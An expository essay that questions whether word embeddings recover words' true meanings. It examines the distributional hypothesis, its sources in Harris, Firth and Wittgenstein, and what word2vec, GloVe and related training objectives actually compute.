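# Do Word Embeddings Recover the True Meaning of Words? What the Distributional Hypothesis Can and Cannot Justify

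## The argument that word vectors hold the true meaning of words

A word embedding is a list of numbers that a computer program learns for a word from text. The program tracks which words appear near each other and gives similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. In the 1950s, the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth linked similarity in meaning to similarity in context, an idea now called the distributional hypothesis. Boleda (2026), in *Distributional Semantics*, traces the first automatic versions of this approach to document search in the 1970s and 1980s, and describes today's large language models, the programs behind chatbots, as a generalization of it.

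Word embeddings work well, and some people conclude from this that the vectors record what words really mean. On this view, a person whose judgment about a word conflicts with its vector is mistaken.

### From counts to cosines

A corpus is the text on which a program trains. Two words co-occur when they appear within a chosen distance of each other in the corpus. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook chapter *Embeddings*, start with four words on either side, while other systems count every word in the same paragraph.

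*Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) illustrates the method with a toy table. Each number shows how often the word on the left co-occurs with the word at the top.

| | paws | bark | wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| cat | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| bird | 0 | 10 | 47 |

Each row is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Three numbers specify a point in ordinary space, which can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to that point. With a real vocabulary, each row has tens of thousands of numbers, most of them zero. Nobody can picture a space with that many dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

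The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

For "dog" and "cat":

- Products: 50×48 + 77×4 + 3×2 = 2,714
- Lengths: √(50² + 77² + 3²) ≈ 91.86 and √(48² + 4² + 2²) ≈ 48.21
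- Cosine: 2,714 ÷ (91.86 × 48.21) ≈ 0.61

For "cat" and "bird":

- Products: 48×0 + 4×10 + 2×47 = 134
- Lengths: 48.21 again, and √(0² + 10² + 47²) ≈ 48.05
- Cosine: 134 ÷ (48.21 × 48.05) ≈ 0.06

The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. On these counts, "cat" is much closer to "dog" than to "bird", as one would hope. Dividing by the lengths keeps a word from looking similar to everything just because it is common.

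The remaining pair, "dog" and "bird", scores 0.21, more than three times the figure for "cat" and "bird". Most of that score comes from the "bark" column. In real text, "bark" near "bird" would usually mean the bark of a tree, but a count of letter strings cannot distinguish that from a dog's bark.

A static embedding gives each word form a single vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, trained static vectors on a students' encyclopedia and found that "fly" had a cosine of 0.69 with "insect", 0.53 with "airplane" and 0.01 with "baseball". The vector for "fly" was an average dominated by the word's other senses, so it captured almost nothing of the baseball sense.

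A contextual embedding gives each occurrence of a word its own vector. The model starts with a static vector for every word or word fragment in the passage, then replaces each one with a weighted blend of the vectors around it, and repeats this through many layers. "Mouse" therefore gets a different vector in "a mouse ran" than in "a mouse broke". Current large language models use contextual embeddings, and Boleda likens the static vectors they start from to the model's lexicon.

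### The argument in five steps

The case for treating embeddings as true meanings runs roughly as follows.

1. A word's co-occurrence with other words gives its meaning.
2. Embeddings capture co-occurrence.
3. Training on enough text averages out individual quirks and leaves one underlying meaning.
4. So the embedding represents the word's real meaning.
5. So a use or judgment that departs from the model is an error.

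This argument is a reconstruction. Parts of it have serious defenders, but it would be unfair to attribute all of it to any of the researchers whose work supports it.

The first two steps draw most on the work of Landauer and Dumais. Their method, latent semantic analysis (LSA), starts from a table like the one above, but with passages of text as columns. They used 60,768 word forms and 30,473 passages, 4.6 million words in all. They then used a mathematical procedure to compress each word's row to about 300 numbers. They tested the result on 80 synonym questions from an English exam for foreign students, taking the option with the highest cosine as the answer. LSA got 64.4% right, while applicants to American colleges who had taken tests containing the same questions averaged 64.5%.

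Landauer and Dumais took this as support for the view that a representation of how people use words captures "much of what we mean by meaning". They name usage and reference (the relation between a word and the thing it is about) as two of the most important aspects of meaning, and they grant that their vectors come from usage. But they reject the view that the result is a statistical illusion. They argue that people need to learn only a small share of words alongside the things they stand for, because a reader can infer most of the rest from other words. This is a bold claim about how people learn, but it is weaker than the claim that co-occurrence is all there is to meaning.

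They also give the best argument for the third step. Without compression, LSA's score on the synonym test, corrected for guessing, dropped from about 53% to 16%, so compressing the table did far more than save space. They explain why with an example. Jack estimates the distances between three houses and tells Jill that A is 5 units from both B and C, and that B and C are 8 apart. He then adds that all three houses are on one straight road. The longest distance must therefore equal the sum of the other two, so Jill changes the estimates to 4.5, 4.5 and 9. She has used each poor estimate to improve the others. They argue that compression does the same for thousands of words at once.

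The correction works only if the road is straight. Landauer and Dumais acknowledge that if the road had been curved, forcing the houses onto a straight line would have added error.

The argument has a second gap. Jill corrects errors in measuring distances that are the same for everyone, but the third step treats differences in how people use a word as if they were measurement errors too. Landauer and Dumais do describe word vectors as meanings averaged over many experiences, but they expect speakers to go on differing. They say a word's place in the space is "much the same—but never identical" from one speaker to the next, and they suggest using LSA to measure how the understanding of a person or a group drifts over time. Measuring these differences doesn't imply that they are mistakes. Landauer was more guarded in a later piece, *On what Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA/LSI) does and doesn't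 do*, which describes the output as the average meaning of words, in an expressly restricted sense of "meaning". Nothing in this work supports the fifth step.

### What "Platonic" means here

The view behind this argument is often called Platonic, after Plato's theory of ideal forms. In that theory, every circle anyone draws is an imperfect approximation of one perfect circle. Applied to words, the view is that a word has one ideal meaning, which its many uses approximate, and that a model trained on enough of those uses can recover it.

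Neither of two papers with Plato in the title takes this view, though both are easy to cite for it. Landauer and Dumais use "Plato's problem" to mean the puzzle of how people know so much more than their experience seems to have taught them. Plato's solution was that people are born with most of their knowledge, and Landauer and Dumais offer LSA as a rival solution. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) instead borrows the allegory of the cave and proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. In its version of the allegory, the training data are the shadows on the wall, and the world casts them.

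Such convergence would give the third step some support, since a structure that many different networks reach is less likely to be an accident of one program. But it would still be a structure in representations of the world, not an ideal meaning for each word. Huh and colleagues draw no conclusion about people whose usage differs from a model's.

### Three things "true meaning" could be

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the phrase "true meaning", which can mean at least three things. An example from Landauer and Dumais helps separate them. They remark that many well-read adults know that the Buddha sat under a banyan tree but have no clear idea what a banyan is.

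The true meaning of "banyan" might be a fact about the world. The word refers to a certain kind of tree, and whether a particular tree is a banyan depends on what kind of tree it is. Botanists can discover things about banyans that no English speaker knew, and a whole community can be wrong about these trees.

A word's true meaning might instead be a shared convention. English speakers happen to use this word for this tree. Someone who applies it to palms breaks the convention and may be corrected, but if everybody began to apply it to palms, the convention would change and nobody would be making a mistake.

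The true meaning of a word might also be a parameter in a statistical model, an unobserved quantity that the modeller assumes produced the text and that a program then estimates. If the model is correct, the "true" value is the one that generated the data. Landauer and Dumais make this kind of assumption when they suppose that words co-occur as they do because of their positions in some source space. They thought it was too early to tell whether their model matched a real mechanism or was a mathematical convenience.

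The well-read adult can be wrong about the tree or about how other people use the word, whereas with a parameter, only the estimate can be wrong. What people say and write is the data, which may be unusual without being mistaken.

The five steps switch between these senses. The first two concern how people use words, which is a matter of convention. The third estimates a parameter. The fourth calls that estimate the word's real meaning, and the fifth uses it to conclude that a speaker is wrong, which requires a convention or a fact about the world.

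### What each step would need

To establish that co-occurrence gives a word its meaning, someone would have to show that the word's distribution in text settles everything about its meaning, including its reference. They would also have to show that the meaning depends on the distribution. Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence may run the other way, with a word's meaning determining how people use it and therefore where it appears. Boleda describes the field's method as reverse engineering from contexts back to meanings. On that account, distribution is evidence of meaning, perhaps excellent evidence, rather than its source.

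The claim that embeddings capture co-occurrence is the most secure of the five, and is largely a matter for mathematics. The open question is which facts about co-occurrence they preserve. This depends on the size of the window, the weighting of the counts and the number of dimensions, and LSA discarded word order altogether. A defender would have to show that embeddings preserve the facts that matter to meaning.

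The averaging step needs evidence that speakers' uses of a word scatter around a single centre, and that training finds it. A bigger corpus cannot show that such a centre exists. If half a community uses a word one way and half another, more text gives a more exact average of the two uses, and that average may be a meaning no one has. The static vector for "fly" is something like this, since it combines the insect and the verb. Contextual embeddings avoid the problem by giving a word a different vector in each context, but a defender of the argument then has to say which of those vectors, or what summary of them, is the word's one meaning.

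To call the embedding the word's real meaning, one needs to check that meaning from outside the model and say which of the three kinds of "true" the check is for. A synonym test is a narrow check on convention, and it cannot show that the vector for "banyan" has anything to do with trees.

The conclusion that a speaker is wrong about a word's meaning requires the most evidence. One would have to show that the speaker meant the word in the same sense as the corpus, that the speaker belongs to the community whose usage the corpus records, that the model's estimate is accurate for this word, and that the speaker should be held to that standard. A baseball fan is right to say that "fly" has a good deal to do with baseball, even if the cosine between the two words' vectors is only 0.01.

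## What the distributional hypothesis claims

The first step of the argument, that a word's co-occurrence with other words gives its meaning, relies on the distributional hypothesis. Writers who invoke it usually cite Harris and Firth, and often the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. The three wrote about different things, and their claims in the cited passages are much weaker than the first step.

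### What Harris, Firth and Wittgenstein wrote

Harris wanted to describe language scientifically without relying on judgments of meaning, so he worked with a word's distribution, the surroundings in which it occurs. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, recount an example from his 1954 paper "Distributional Structure". "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" have nearly the same surroundings, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some.

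*The distributional hypothesis* (Sahlgren, 2008) quotes the central passage from Harris. If we consider words A and B more different in meaning than A and C, Harris writes, we will often find that the distributions of A and B differ more as well. He summarizes this as "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". Harris starts from differences in meaning that someone has already judged, compares pairs of words, and says the pattern holds "often". He also granted that linguists cannot fully define a word's meaning from the words that occur with it. In 1951 he had already pointed out that "bumped into a pole" could describe a minor accident or a chance meeting with an East European.

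Harris made stronger claims elsewhere. *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research* (Lenci, 2008) quotes his presumption, also from 1951, that any two words or word parts with different meanings differ somewhere in distribution. By 1968 he held that the "linguistic meanings" a structure carries can come only from relations among its elements. This claim covers only linguistic meaning, since he left the social side of meaning outside linguistics altogether.

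Firth, by contrast, put social life at the centre of his account of meaning. In *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930–1955* (1957), he compares analysing meaning to splitting light into a spectrum. A linguist examines an utterance at several levels: the situation in which people speak, the words that habitually occur together (collocation), grammar and sound. "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" is about collocation. It follows examples such as "You silly ass!", from which he concludes only that *one* of the meanings of "ass" is its habitual company. "They are milking the cows" likewise indicates part of the meaning of "cows", since nobody says it of tigresses.

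Shortly after the famous sentence, Firth warns that collocation "is not to be interpreted as context". His idea of context included the people present, what they say and do, the relevant objects, and the effect of the words. He also mentions theories of distribution he had once held and since abandoned. He still thought distribution was useful, but not as the main principle of a theory.

Langendoen (1964), reviewing the volume that contained Firth's essay, criticised both halves of this account. He objected that Firth and his colleagues had never shown how to isolate even one element of a situation, so nobody could test what situations contribute to meaning. He also argued that meaning by collocation gets the explanation backwards. Firth had written that one of the meanings of "night" is its tendency to occur with "dark". Langendoen replied that "dark" and "night" each have a meaning already,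 and that a general rule combines these meanings into the meaning of the phrase. The second objection applies to anyone who derives a word's meaning from its neighbours.

The slogan that meaning is use comes from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he says that the meaning of a word is its use in the language, but only "for a large class of cases - though not for all". He counts what people do as part of use. In an early example, someone gives a shopkeeper a slip marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens the drawer of apples, checks the colour against a sample and counts out five. Wittgenstein calls such a mixture of words and actions a language-game, a term meant to stress that speaking is "part of an activity, or a form of life". A corpus would contain the words on the slip but not the drawer, the sample or the counting. Hertzberg, in *In the midst of language*,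 denies that Wittgenstein was proposing any account of how expressions relate to their meanings. On this interpretation, Wittgenstein was suggesting a way of looking at what people do when they speak.

### How the three became one

Gastaldi (2021), in *Why can computers understand natural language?*, describes how the three views merged. A common summary is that the circumstances of a word's use define its meaning. "Circumstances" suggests situations like the one in the shop, but the program counts neighbouring words, which are taken as a stand-in for the circumstances. Gastaldi doubts this parallel between neighbouring words and circumstances.

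Firth made it easier to merge Wittgenstein's idea of meaning as use with the distributional hypothesis. He quotes Wittgenstein on use just before his line about knowing a word by the company it keeps, although he applies the quotation to situations, not neighbouring words. In 1964, Langendoen doubted that Wittgenstein had meant a word's occurrence among other words.

The summaries also differ in direction. Among those that Sahlgren collects, one is that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, and another is that words that occur in the same contexts tend to have similar meanings. The first could be true and the second false if all synonyms shared contexts but many pairs of words that are not synonyms did too.

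Brunila and LaViolette note that the papers that introduced compressed word vectors in the 1990s, including the one by Landauer and Dumais, generally cited neither Harris nor Firth. The two became standard citations after 2013, when the program word2vec made word embeddings popular. Much of the field thus adopted the theory to justify a method that already worked. Citing Harris and Firth therefore adds little support to the first step, though this history is no objection to the method itself.

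### Three readings of the hypothesis

On the **correlational reading**, the hypothesis is that, across many pairs of words, the more similar two words' distributions are, the more similar their meanings tend to be.

This is the core of what Lenci calls the weak hypothesis. Lenci describes meaning here as a latent (hidden) variable that gives rise to the observable distributions. Beth Levin, for example, groups English verbs by the sentence patterns they allow, then looks for the shared element of meaning that explains each group. Harris's 1954 passage also fits the correlational reading, though without Lenci's view of the cause. To support this reading, researchers can compare people's similarity ratings for a broad sample of word pairs with the words' distributions, as Rubenstein and Goodenough did for synonyms in 1965. If the correlation holds, distribution is a useful estimate of similarity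 in meaning, with some margin of error.

The **cognitive reading** is that encountering a word in many contexts helps cause a person's mental representation of it. Lenci calls this the strong hypothesis and credits it to the psychologists George Miller and Walter Charles, who proposed in 1991 that people abstract a "contextual representation" from such encounters. Landauer and Dumais's theory of vocabulary learning also falls under this reading.

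A correlation with ratings is weak evidence for the cognitive reading, because meaning could be shaping the distributions instead. Better evidence would come from changing the contexts in which people meet a word and checking whether their understanding changes. Lenci also cites experiments by Onnis and colleagues on tendencies like that of "cause" to occur with bad events. They found that such tendencies affect how people process sentences. If the cognitive reading is right, people who have read and heard different things will have somewhat different meanings for the same word. A model trained on one corpus would then reflect one possible reading history, and its version of a word's meaning would be no more authoritative than that of a person with a different history.

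The **constitutive reading** says that a word's meaning is its distribution and nothing more. It is easy to confuse with the cognitive reading. Lenci's heading for the strong hypothesis mentions a "constitutive role", but his definition concerns causes, and distribution could cause a word's meaning without being that meaning. Arseniev-Koehler (2021), in *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings*, describes a strongest reading that combines the two, on which a word's meaning is its pattern of use and people learn the meaning from that pattern.

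Sahlgren comes closest to holding the constitutive reading, but restricts it to the meanings "that are in the text", as opposed to those in people's heads or out in the world. Experiments alone could not establish the reading without this restriction. That would also require an argument that distribution both determines meaning and is its source.

Sahlgren accepts that an entirely different set of texts yields an entirely different model. If meaning just is distribution, then a word has one meaning in a collection of newspapers and another in a collection of novels, with no truer meaning beyond these, which Platonic defenders of this view would not want.

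### Why a correlation is not enough

The plentiful evidence for the correlational reading does not establish the constitutive one, because even perfectly correlated things need not be identical. The height of the mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature, for example, but temperature is not a length. Harris's presumption that every difference in meaning comes with some difference in distribution would not make meaning identical to distribution either, just as people are not sets of fingerprints even though no two people have the same ones.

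The correlational reading also doesn't specify what any single word means. Someone who learns that two words of an unfamiliar language are near-synonyms still doesn't know whether the words concern eye doctors or soup. More comparisons would show which words group together, but the learner would need to know what some of the words meant to interpret the rest.

Finally, a trend over a whole vocabulary allows exceptions. Even with a very good correlation of 0.8 between distributional similarity and people's ratings, a linear prediction from distribution would leave 36% of the variance in the ratings unexplained (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). When a speaker and a model disagree about a particular pair of words, the overall correlation doesn't show whether the speaker is mistaken or the pair is an exception.

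### The case for the constitutive reading

The constitutive reading therefore needs its own argument, and the best one comes from structuralism, the view that language is a system whose parts get their identity from their relations to one another. This view goes back to the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who compared language to chess. A bishop is a bishop because of how it moves and how that differs from the moves of other pieces, so a bottle cap could serve as one. A word likewise has a *valeur*, a value that consists in its differences from other words. French "mouton" covers both the animal and its meat, while English uses "sheep" for the animal and "mutton" for the meat. "Sheep" and "mouton" can therefore refer to the same animal and still differ in value.

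Sahlgren builds on this by arguing that if linguistic meaning consists of relations between words, and distributional models record those relations, then the models give a complete account of linguistic meaning. Critics who complain that the models leave out the world are asking for something structuralists never counted as linguistic meaning. Harris adds a reason not to look beyond relations between words. As Brunila and LaViolette explain, he thought linguists can state meanings only in language, since people must eventually define any other set of symbols in ordinary words.

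A related defence comes from conceptual-role theories in philosophy, on which an expression's meaning is its role in thought and reasoning. For example, someone seems to have mastered the word "and" if they infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet" and will join any two claims they accept with "and". The word doesn't name an object they could point to. If all words worked this way, and if text displayed their roles, a model of text could in principle capture their meanings.

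There are good replies to both defences. The sheep example separates value from reference, so a complete account of value would still cover only one part of meaning. Sahlgren avoids this objection by restricting the claim to meanings in the text, but the restricted claim can't replace the first step of the argument about true meanings, which was about meaning without qualification.

The chess comparison raises another difficulty, because the rules define a bishop regardless of how often players move it. Saussure likewise distinguished the system of a language from what individuals say with it. A corpus records what people said, so it is more like a collection of games than a rulebook. One might work out many of the rules from enough games, but an opening that players seldom choose is still legal. Embeddings start from frequencies, so a defender has to explain how to separate the rules from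 habits.

Word counts can similarly fail to match conceptual roles. Anyone who knows what a banana is can infer that a ripe one is probably yellow, but writers have little reason to say so. In work that Lenci summarises, Baroni and Lenci found that distributional models had clear difficulty with the parts of objects and with typical colours, including the yellow of bananas. Text also contains plenty of bad inferences, which do not become part of a word's meaning just because many people write them down.

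Both defences also assume that speakers share one system. Harris thought the speech of a person or community was usually consistent enough to describe as a single dialect. Brunila and LaViolette note that the sociolinguist William Labov disputed this after finding that most of the New Yorkers he studied were inconsistent even in their own speech.

### Words found together and words that replace each other

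Structuralists distinguish two kinds of relation between words, and "similar distribution" can refer to either. Words have a syntagmatic relation when they occur together, as "wolf" and "hungry" do in "the wolf is hungry". They have a paradigmatic relation when one can take the other's place, as "thirsty" can replace "hungry" in that sentence.

Sahlgren trained one model for each relation on ten million words of English at high-school level. The syntagmatic model counted which words appeared in the same sections of about 150 words. Its nearest neighbours for "knife" included "cut", "blade", "Noni" and "Nimuk". Noni and Nimuk are a boy and his dog in a story in which a knife is important. The paradigmatic model compared words by the two words on either side of them, and it put "knife" near "hammer", "shovel" and "pencil". "Spoon" appeared in both lists. Neither list is the correct one, and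 the person who builds the model chooses between them.

Firth's remark about company concerns syntagmatic relations, which hold between words that occur together, whereas a high cosine often reflects a paradigmatic relation, which holds between words that can replace each other. Gastaldi illustrates the difference with "my" and "house". In a large corpus of American English, "my" appears within two words of "house" in 8,665 of 316,928 cases, or about 2.7%, yet the cosine between them is 0.04. "Bungalow" appears that close to "house" in only three cases. Writers usually choose either "house" or "bungalow" for a given spot, so words with similar meanings may seldom appear together. Gastaldi cites a study of LSA in which over 99% of the word pairs that scored as highly similar never appeared in the same passage.

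Gastaldi also shows that the two relations are hard to separate in practice. "San" and "Francisco" are a clear example of words that occur together but cannot replace each other. In a model that compares the five words on either side of each, they still look like substitutes, because they share eight of their ten neighbours every time the name appears.

### Antonyms, weekdays, names and rare words

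"Hot" and "cold" both describe water, weather, coffee and hands. Because they fit so many of the same sentences, a paradigmatic model tends to place them close together, although they are opposites. Sahlgren defends this by arguing that people have a broad notion of similarity that covers antonyms as well as synonyms, and that they rate it quickly and with high agreement. This seems fair, since "hot" is more like "cold" than like "Tuesday". The defence preserves the correlational reading by broadening similarity, so a high score no longer shows whether two words mean the same or the opposite. A defender of the constitutive reading can point out that the two distributions still differ somewhere, for example in "boiling hot" and "ice cold". But someone would still have to show that those differences make the words opposites, which the cosine does not do.

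"Monday" and "Tuesday" are co-hyponyms, words for different members of the same category. They fit nearly all the same sentences, but they name different days. Firth thought that collocations could distinguish the English names of days from those in Chinese or Hindi, and he singled out Sunday, Monday, Friday and Saturday as interesting, but did not mention Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. Tuesday differs from the other days mainly in its place in the week. Text contains that information in phrases such as "the day after Monday", but two vectors can be close without showing which day comes first.

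Lenci makes the problem precise with inferences. If John drives a car, then he drives a vehicle, but it does not follow that he drives a van. Nor does it follow from his driving a vehicle that he drives a car. The cosine of "car" and "vehicle" is the same in either order, so it cannot represent an inference that works in only one direction. Lenci was writing about the models of 2008 and left open whether better ones would overcome this. Large language models now handle such inferences well, but they do far more than compute the cosine between two word vectors.

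Proper names are harder for the constitutive reading to explain. "Noni" is near "knife" because of what happened in one story. If the story had been about a kite, the name would have had different neighbours while still naming the same boy. Its distribution reflects what people wrote about him, so on the constitutive reading each new episode would change what his name means. Just after his remark about use, Wittgenstein adds that people sometimes explain the meaning of a name by pointing to its bearer.

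A model has few contexts to count for a rare word. Sahlgren notes that most words never co-occur, and that smaller windows make this worse. On the correlational reading, this is only a practical problem, because an estimate from three occurrences will be poor. Anyone who holds the cognitive reading has to explain how people understand a word they have met once, perhaps from a definition or from seeing the thing itself. On the constitutive reading, a word that occurs once in a corpus has a meaning made up of a single context.

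A defender could reply that a word's distribution includes every context in which it *could* appear, and Lenci's statement of the hypothesis does refer to the contexts in which expressions "can appear". "Oculist" would then have a full distribution even in a corpus where it occurs once. But possible contexts cannot explain a word's meaning if that meaning determines which contexts are possible. "The oculist tested my eyes" is a natural sentence, and "the oculist evaporated" an odd one, largely because of what "oculist" means.

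## What training on co-occurrence computes

We can use mathematics to test the second step of the argument, that embeddings capture co-occurrence. The training procedures for static embeddings are simple enough that researchers have worked out their target values.

### Skip-gram with negative sampling

The best-known procedure is word2vec's skip-gram with negative sampling, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google presented in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013). It trains a model to distinguish real pairs of words from fake ones, without ever building a table of counts.

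1. The program moves through the corpus and pairs each word with every word in a window around it. In "the dog began to bark", a window of three words on either side pairs "dog" with "the", "began", "to" and "bark".
2. Every word has two vectors, a word vector for when it is at the centre of the window and a context vector for when it is a neighbour. Their starting values contain no information about the words.
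3. For each real pair, the program draws *k* fake neighbours at random, favouring common words.
4. For each pair, real or fake, it takes the dot product of the word vector and the context vector, which is the sum of products that cosine similarity also uses. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns it into a probability that the pair is real.
5. The program adjusts both vectors slightly, to raise this probability for real pairs and lower it for fake ones.

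At the end, users normally keep the word vectors and throw the context vectors away.

*word2vec Explained* (Goldberg and Levy, 2014) gives reasons for using fake pairs and for giving each word two vectors. Without the fake pairs, the program could get a perfect score by giving every word the same vector, with a dot product of about 40 for every pair. Words seldom appear near themselves, so the model should give "dog" next to "dog" a low probability, which requires a negative dot product. If each word had only one vector, this would be the dot product of a vector with itself, which is a sum of squares and cannot be negative.

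### The number that training aims for

Let x be the dot product of the vectors for a word w and a context c. Suppose the corpus yields N word-context pairs, of which n(w) have w as the centre word, n(c) have c as the neighbour, and n(w,c) have both.

The program draws k fake neighbours for each of the n(w) pairs. If it draws them in proportion to their frequency, c comes up in a share n(c)/N of the draws. On average, then, w meets c this many times:

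- Real pairs: R = n(w,c)
- Fake pairs: F = k · n(w) · n(c) / N

The part of the training objective that depends on x is

R · log σ(x) + F · log σ(−x)

The R term grows as x rises, and the F term grows as x falls. The best compromise is where the derivative is zero:

R · σ(−x) − F · σ(x) = 0

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, this gives eˣ = R/F, and therefore

x = log [ n(w,c) · N / (n(w) · n(c)) ] − log k

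The first logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, which is the logarithm of the ratio of how often they co-occur to how often they would by chance. Training therefore pushes the dot product toward PMI minus log k. Levy and Goldberg derived this result in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014).

Suppose a small corpus yields 1,000 pairs. "Dog" is in 100 of them, "bark" is in 50, and 20 contain both. By chance, we would expect 100 × 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5 pairs to contain both, so their PMI is log(20/5) = log 4, or about 1.39. With k = 5, the program also produces about 25 fake pairs of "dog" and "bark", and the target becomes log(20/25), or about −0.22. With k = 15, the target is about −1.32.

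"Dog" and "bark" co-occur four times as often as chance would predict, yet their dot product can be positive or negative depending on the training setting k. The 2013 paper recommends a k of 5 to 20 for small corpora and 2 to 5 for large ones, for practical reasons unrelated to either word. Log k is the same for every pair, so it does not affect which pairs have higher targets. In practice, though, changing k does more than shift all the targets equally. When Levy and Goldberg raised it from 1 to 15, word2vec's accuracy on a mixed set of analogy questions rose from 54.0% to 61.9%.

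The formula also doesn't directly describe the usual comparison, which is between two *word* vectors. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan explain in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* that the dot product of a word vector and a context vector measures the syntagmatic relation between two words, while the similarity of two word vectors measures the paradigmatic one.

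Training sets the dot products between word vectors and context vectors, and the similarity between two word vectors follows less directly. If "dog" and "cat" have high dot products with the same context vectors, their own vectors should point in similar directions. In 2014, Goldberg and Levy called this intuition "very hand-wavy" and said they "don't really know" why the method gives good word representations.

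### When the result holds

The derivation assumes that each dot product can take its best value without affecting the others, which requires vectors with enough dimensions. Levy and Goldberg trained on an English Wikipedia corpus with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, which makes about 36 billion pairs of word and context. Even with 1,000 dimensions, the two sets of vectors contain only about 380 million numbers, or roughly one for every 95 dot products. The dot products therefore cannot all take their best values, and training allows larger errors on rare pairs because frequent pairs count for more in the objective.

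Training departs from the ideal in two other ways. Most pairs of words never co-occur, so their PMI is log 0, or minus infinity, which no dot product of actual vectors can reach. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan note that settling for a value like −5 instead adds almost nothing to the training loss. The derivation also assumes that the program draws fake neighbours in proportion to their frequency, whereas word2vec first raises each frequency to the power of 3/4. A word 100 times as common as another is then only about 32 times as likely to be drawn. This changes the "chance" baseline in the PMI and lowers the score of pairs that include a rare context.

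Levy and Goldberg measured how far word2vec was from the best possible value of its objective. With k = 1, the gap was 31.4% at 100 dimensions and 7.4% at 1,000. They also tested an uncompressed table of PMI values with the negative ones set to zero, which came within 0.0001% of the optimum. Yet the table did much worse than word2vec on grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", with 44.5% correct against 59% at the same k. Some of word2vec's success therefore comes from the way it departs from PMI. Levy and Goldberg suspect that it gains from giving more weight to frequent pairs.

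### GloVe

GloVe, a rival to word2vec, starts from a table of counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, motivate it with the words "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" was about 12 times as likely to appear near "steam". For "water", which is related to both, and "fashion", which is related to neither, the ratio was close to 1. Ratios of this kind pick out the contexts that distinguish two words, and Pennington and colleagues looked for vectors whose differences would reproduce them. This led them to the target

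w · c + b(w) + b(c) = log n(w,c)

Here w · c is again a dot product, and b(w) and b(c) are biases, extra numbers the program learns for each word and each context. Training minimizes the squared error, with less weight on pairs that co-occur fewer than 100 times.

GloVe differs from word2vec in three main ways. First, it ignores pairs that never co-occur, whereas word2vec can draw them as fakes and push their dot products down. Second, its biases can absorb some of the effect of word frequency. As Levy and colleagues point out, the dot product would be PMI minus log N if the biases equaled log n(w) and log n(c), but training doesn't require them to. Third, GloVe's final embedding for a word is the sum of its word vector and its context vector, so two words score as similar if they share contexts or appear near each other.

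Despite these differences, the methods all approximate a large table of associations between words by multiplying two much smaller tables. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) extends Levy and Goldberg's result to a broad class of embedding methods that work this way.

### Which patterns survive compression

Levy and Goldberg's result identifies the table that word2vec tries to reproduce, but not which approximation it reaches when there are too few dimensions. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved this for a close relative of word2vec. They replaced the objective with a simpler approximation, gave each word one vector instead of two, and adjusted the weights so that every pair counts equally. The target for words i and j is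 then

M(i,j) = [P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)]

P(i,j) is the share of pairs that contain both words, and P(i)P(j) is the share expected by chance. For "dog" and "bark", M is (0.02 − 0.005)/0.0125 = 1.2, not far from their PMI of 1.39. M always lies between −2 and 2, so a pair that never co-occurs has an M of −2, whereas its PMI is minus infinity.

Mathematically, a symmetric table like M is a sum of patterns called eigenmodes. Each pattern has a strength λ and gives every word a score v. It adds λ · v(i) · v(j) to the cell for words i and j, so a pattern in which political words score highly raises the cells for pairs of political words. A model with d dimensions learns the d strongest patterns, and the vector for word i is

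( √λ₁ · v₁(i), √λ₂ · v₂(i), …, √λ_d · v_d(i) )

This holds up to a rotation of the whole space, which leaves every dot product unchanged. If the vectors start very small, training picks up the patterns one at a time, strongest first, and a pattern half as strong takes roughly twice as long to appear. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as using fewer dimensions.

Karkada and colleagues trained such a model on two billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. The words closest to the strongest pattern were people's names, such as "Jones" and "David". The second pattern concerned government, and the third concerned geography. The words closest to the hundredth pattern included "doctor", "bar", "disc" and "Oregon", and had no obvious theme.

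The full table has 10,000 patterns, and the model keeps only the 200 that explain the most about co-occurrence across the whole vocabulary. A distinction that matters for only a handful of words may belong to a weak pattern and be lost, even if it is important to the people who use those words.

Discarding patterns can also help. Karkada and colleagues looked at the differences between the vectors of related words, such as "went" and "going". A few strong patterns accounted for most of what these differences had in common, while many of the weaker ones added noise. This gives some support to the third step of the argument, as did the improvement Landauer and Dumais got from compression. But "noise" here means any pattern that does not help with a particular kind of analogy. A pattern that interferes with verb-tense analogies may still reflect how people really use other groups of words.

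The exact solution applies to the simplified model, and the link to word2vec itself is empirical but strong. On a standard set of analogies, word2vec got 68.0% right and the simplified model got 65.1%. Their main patterns also closely matched. A direct least-squares compression of the PMI table got only 8.4% of the analogies right.

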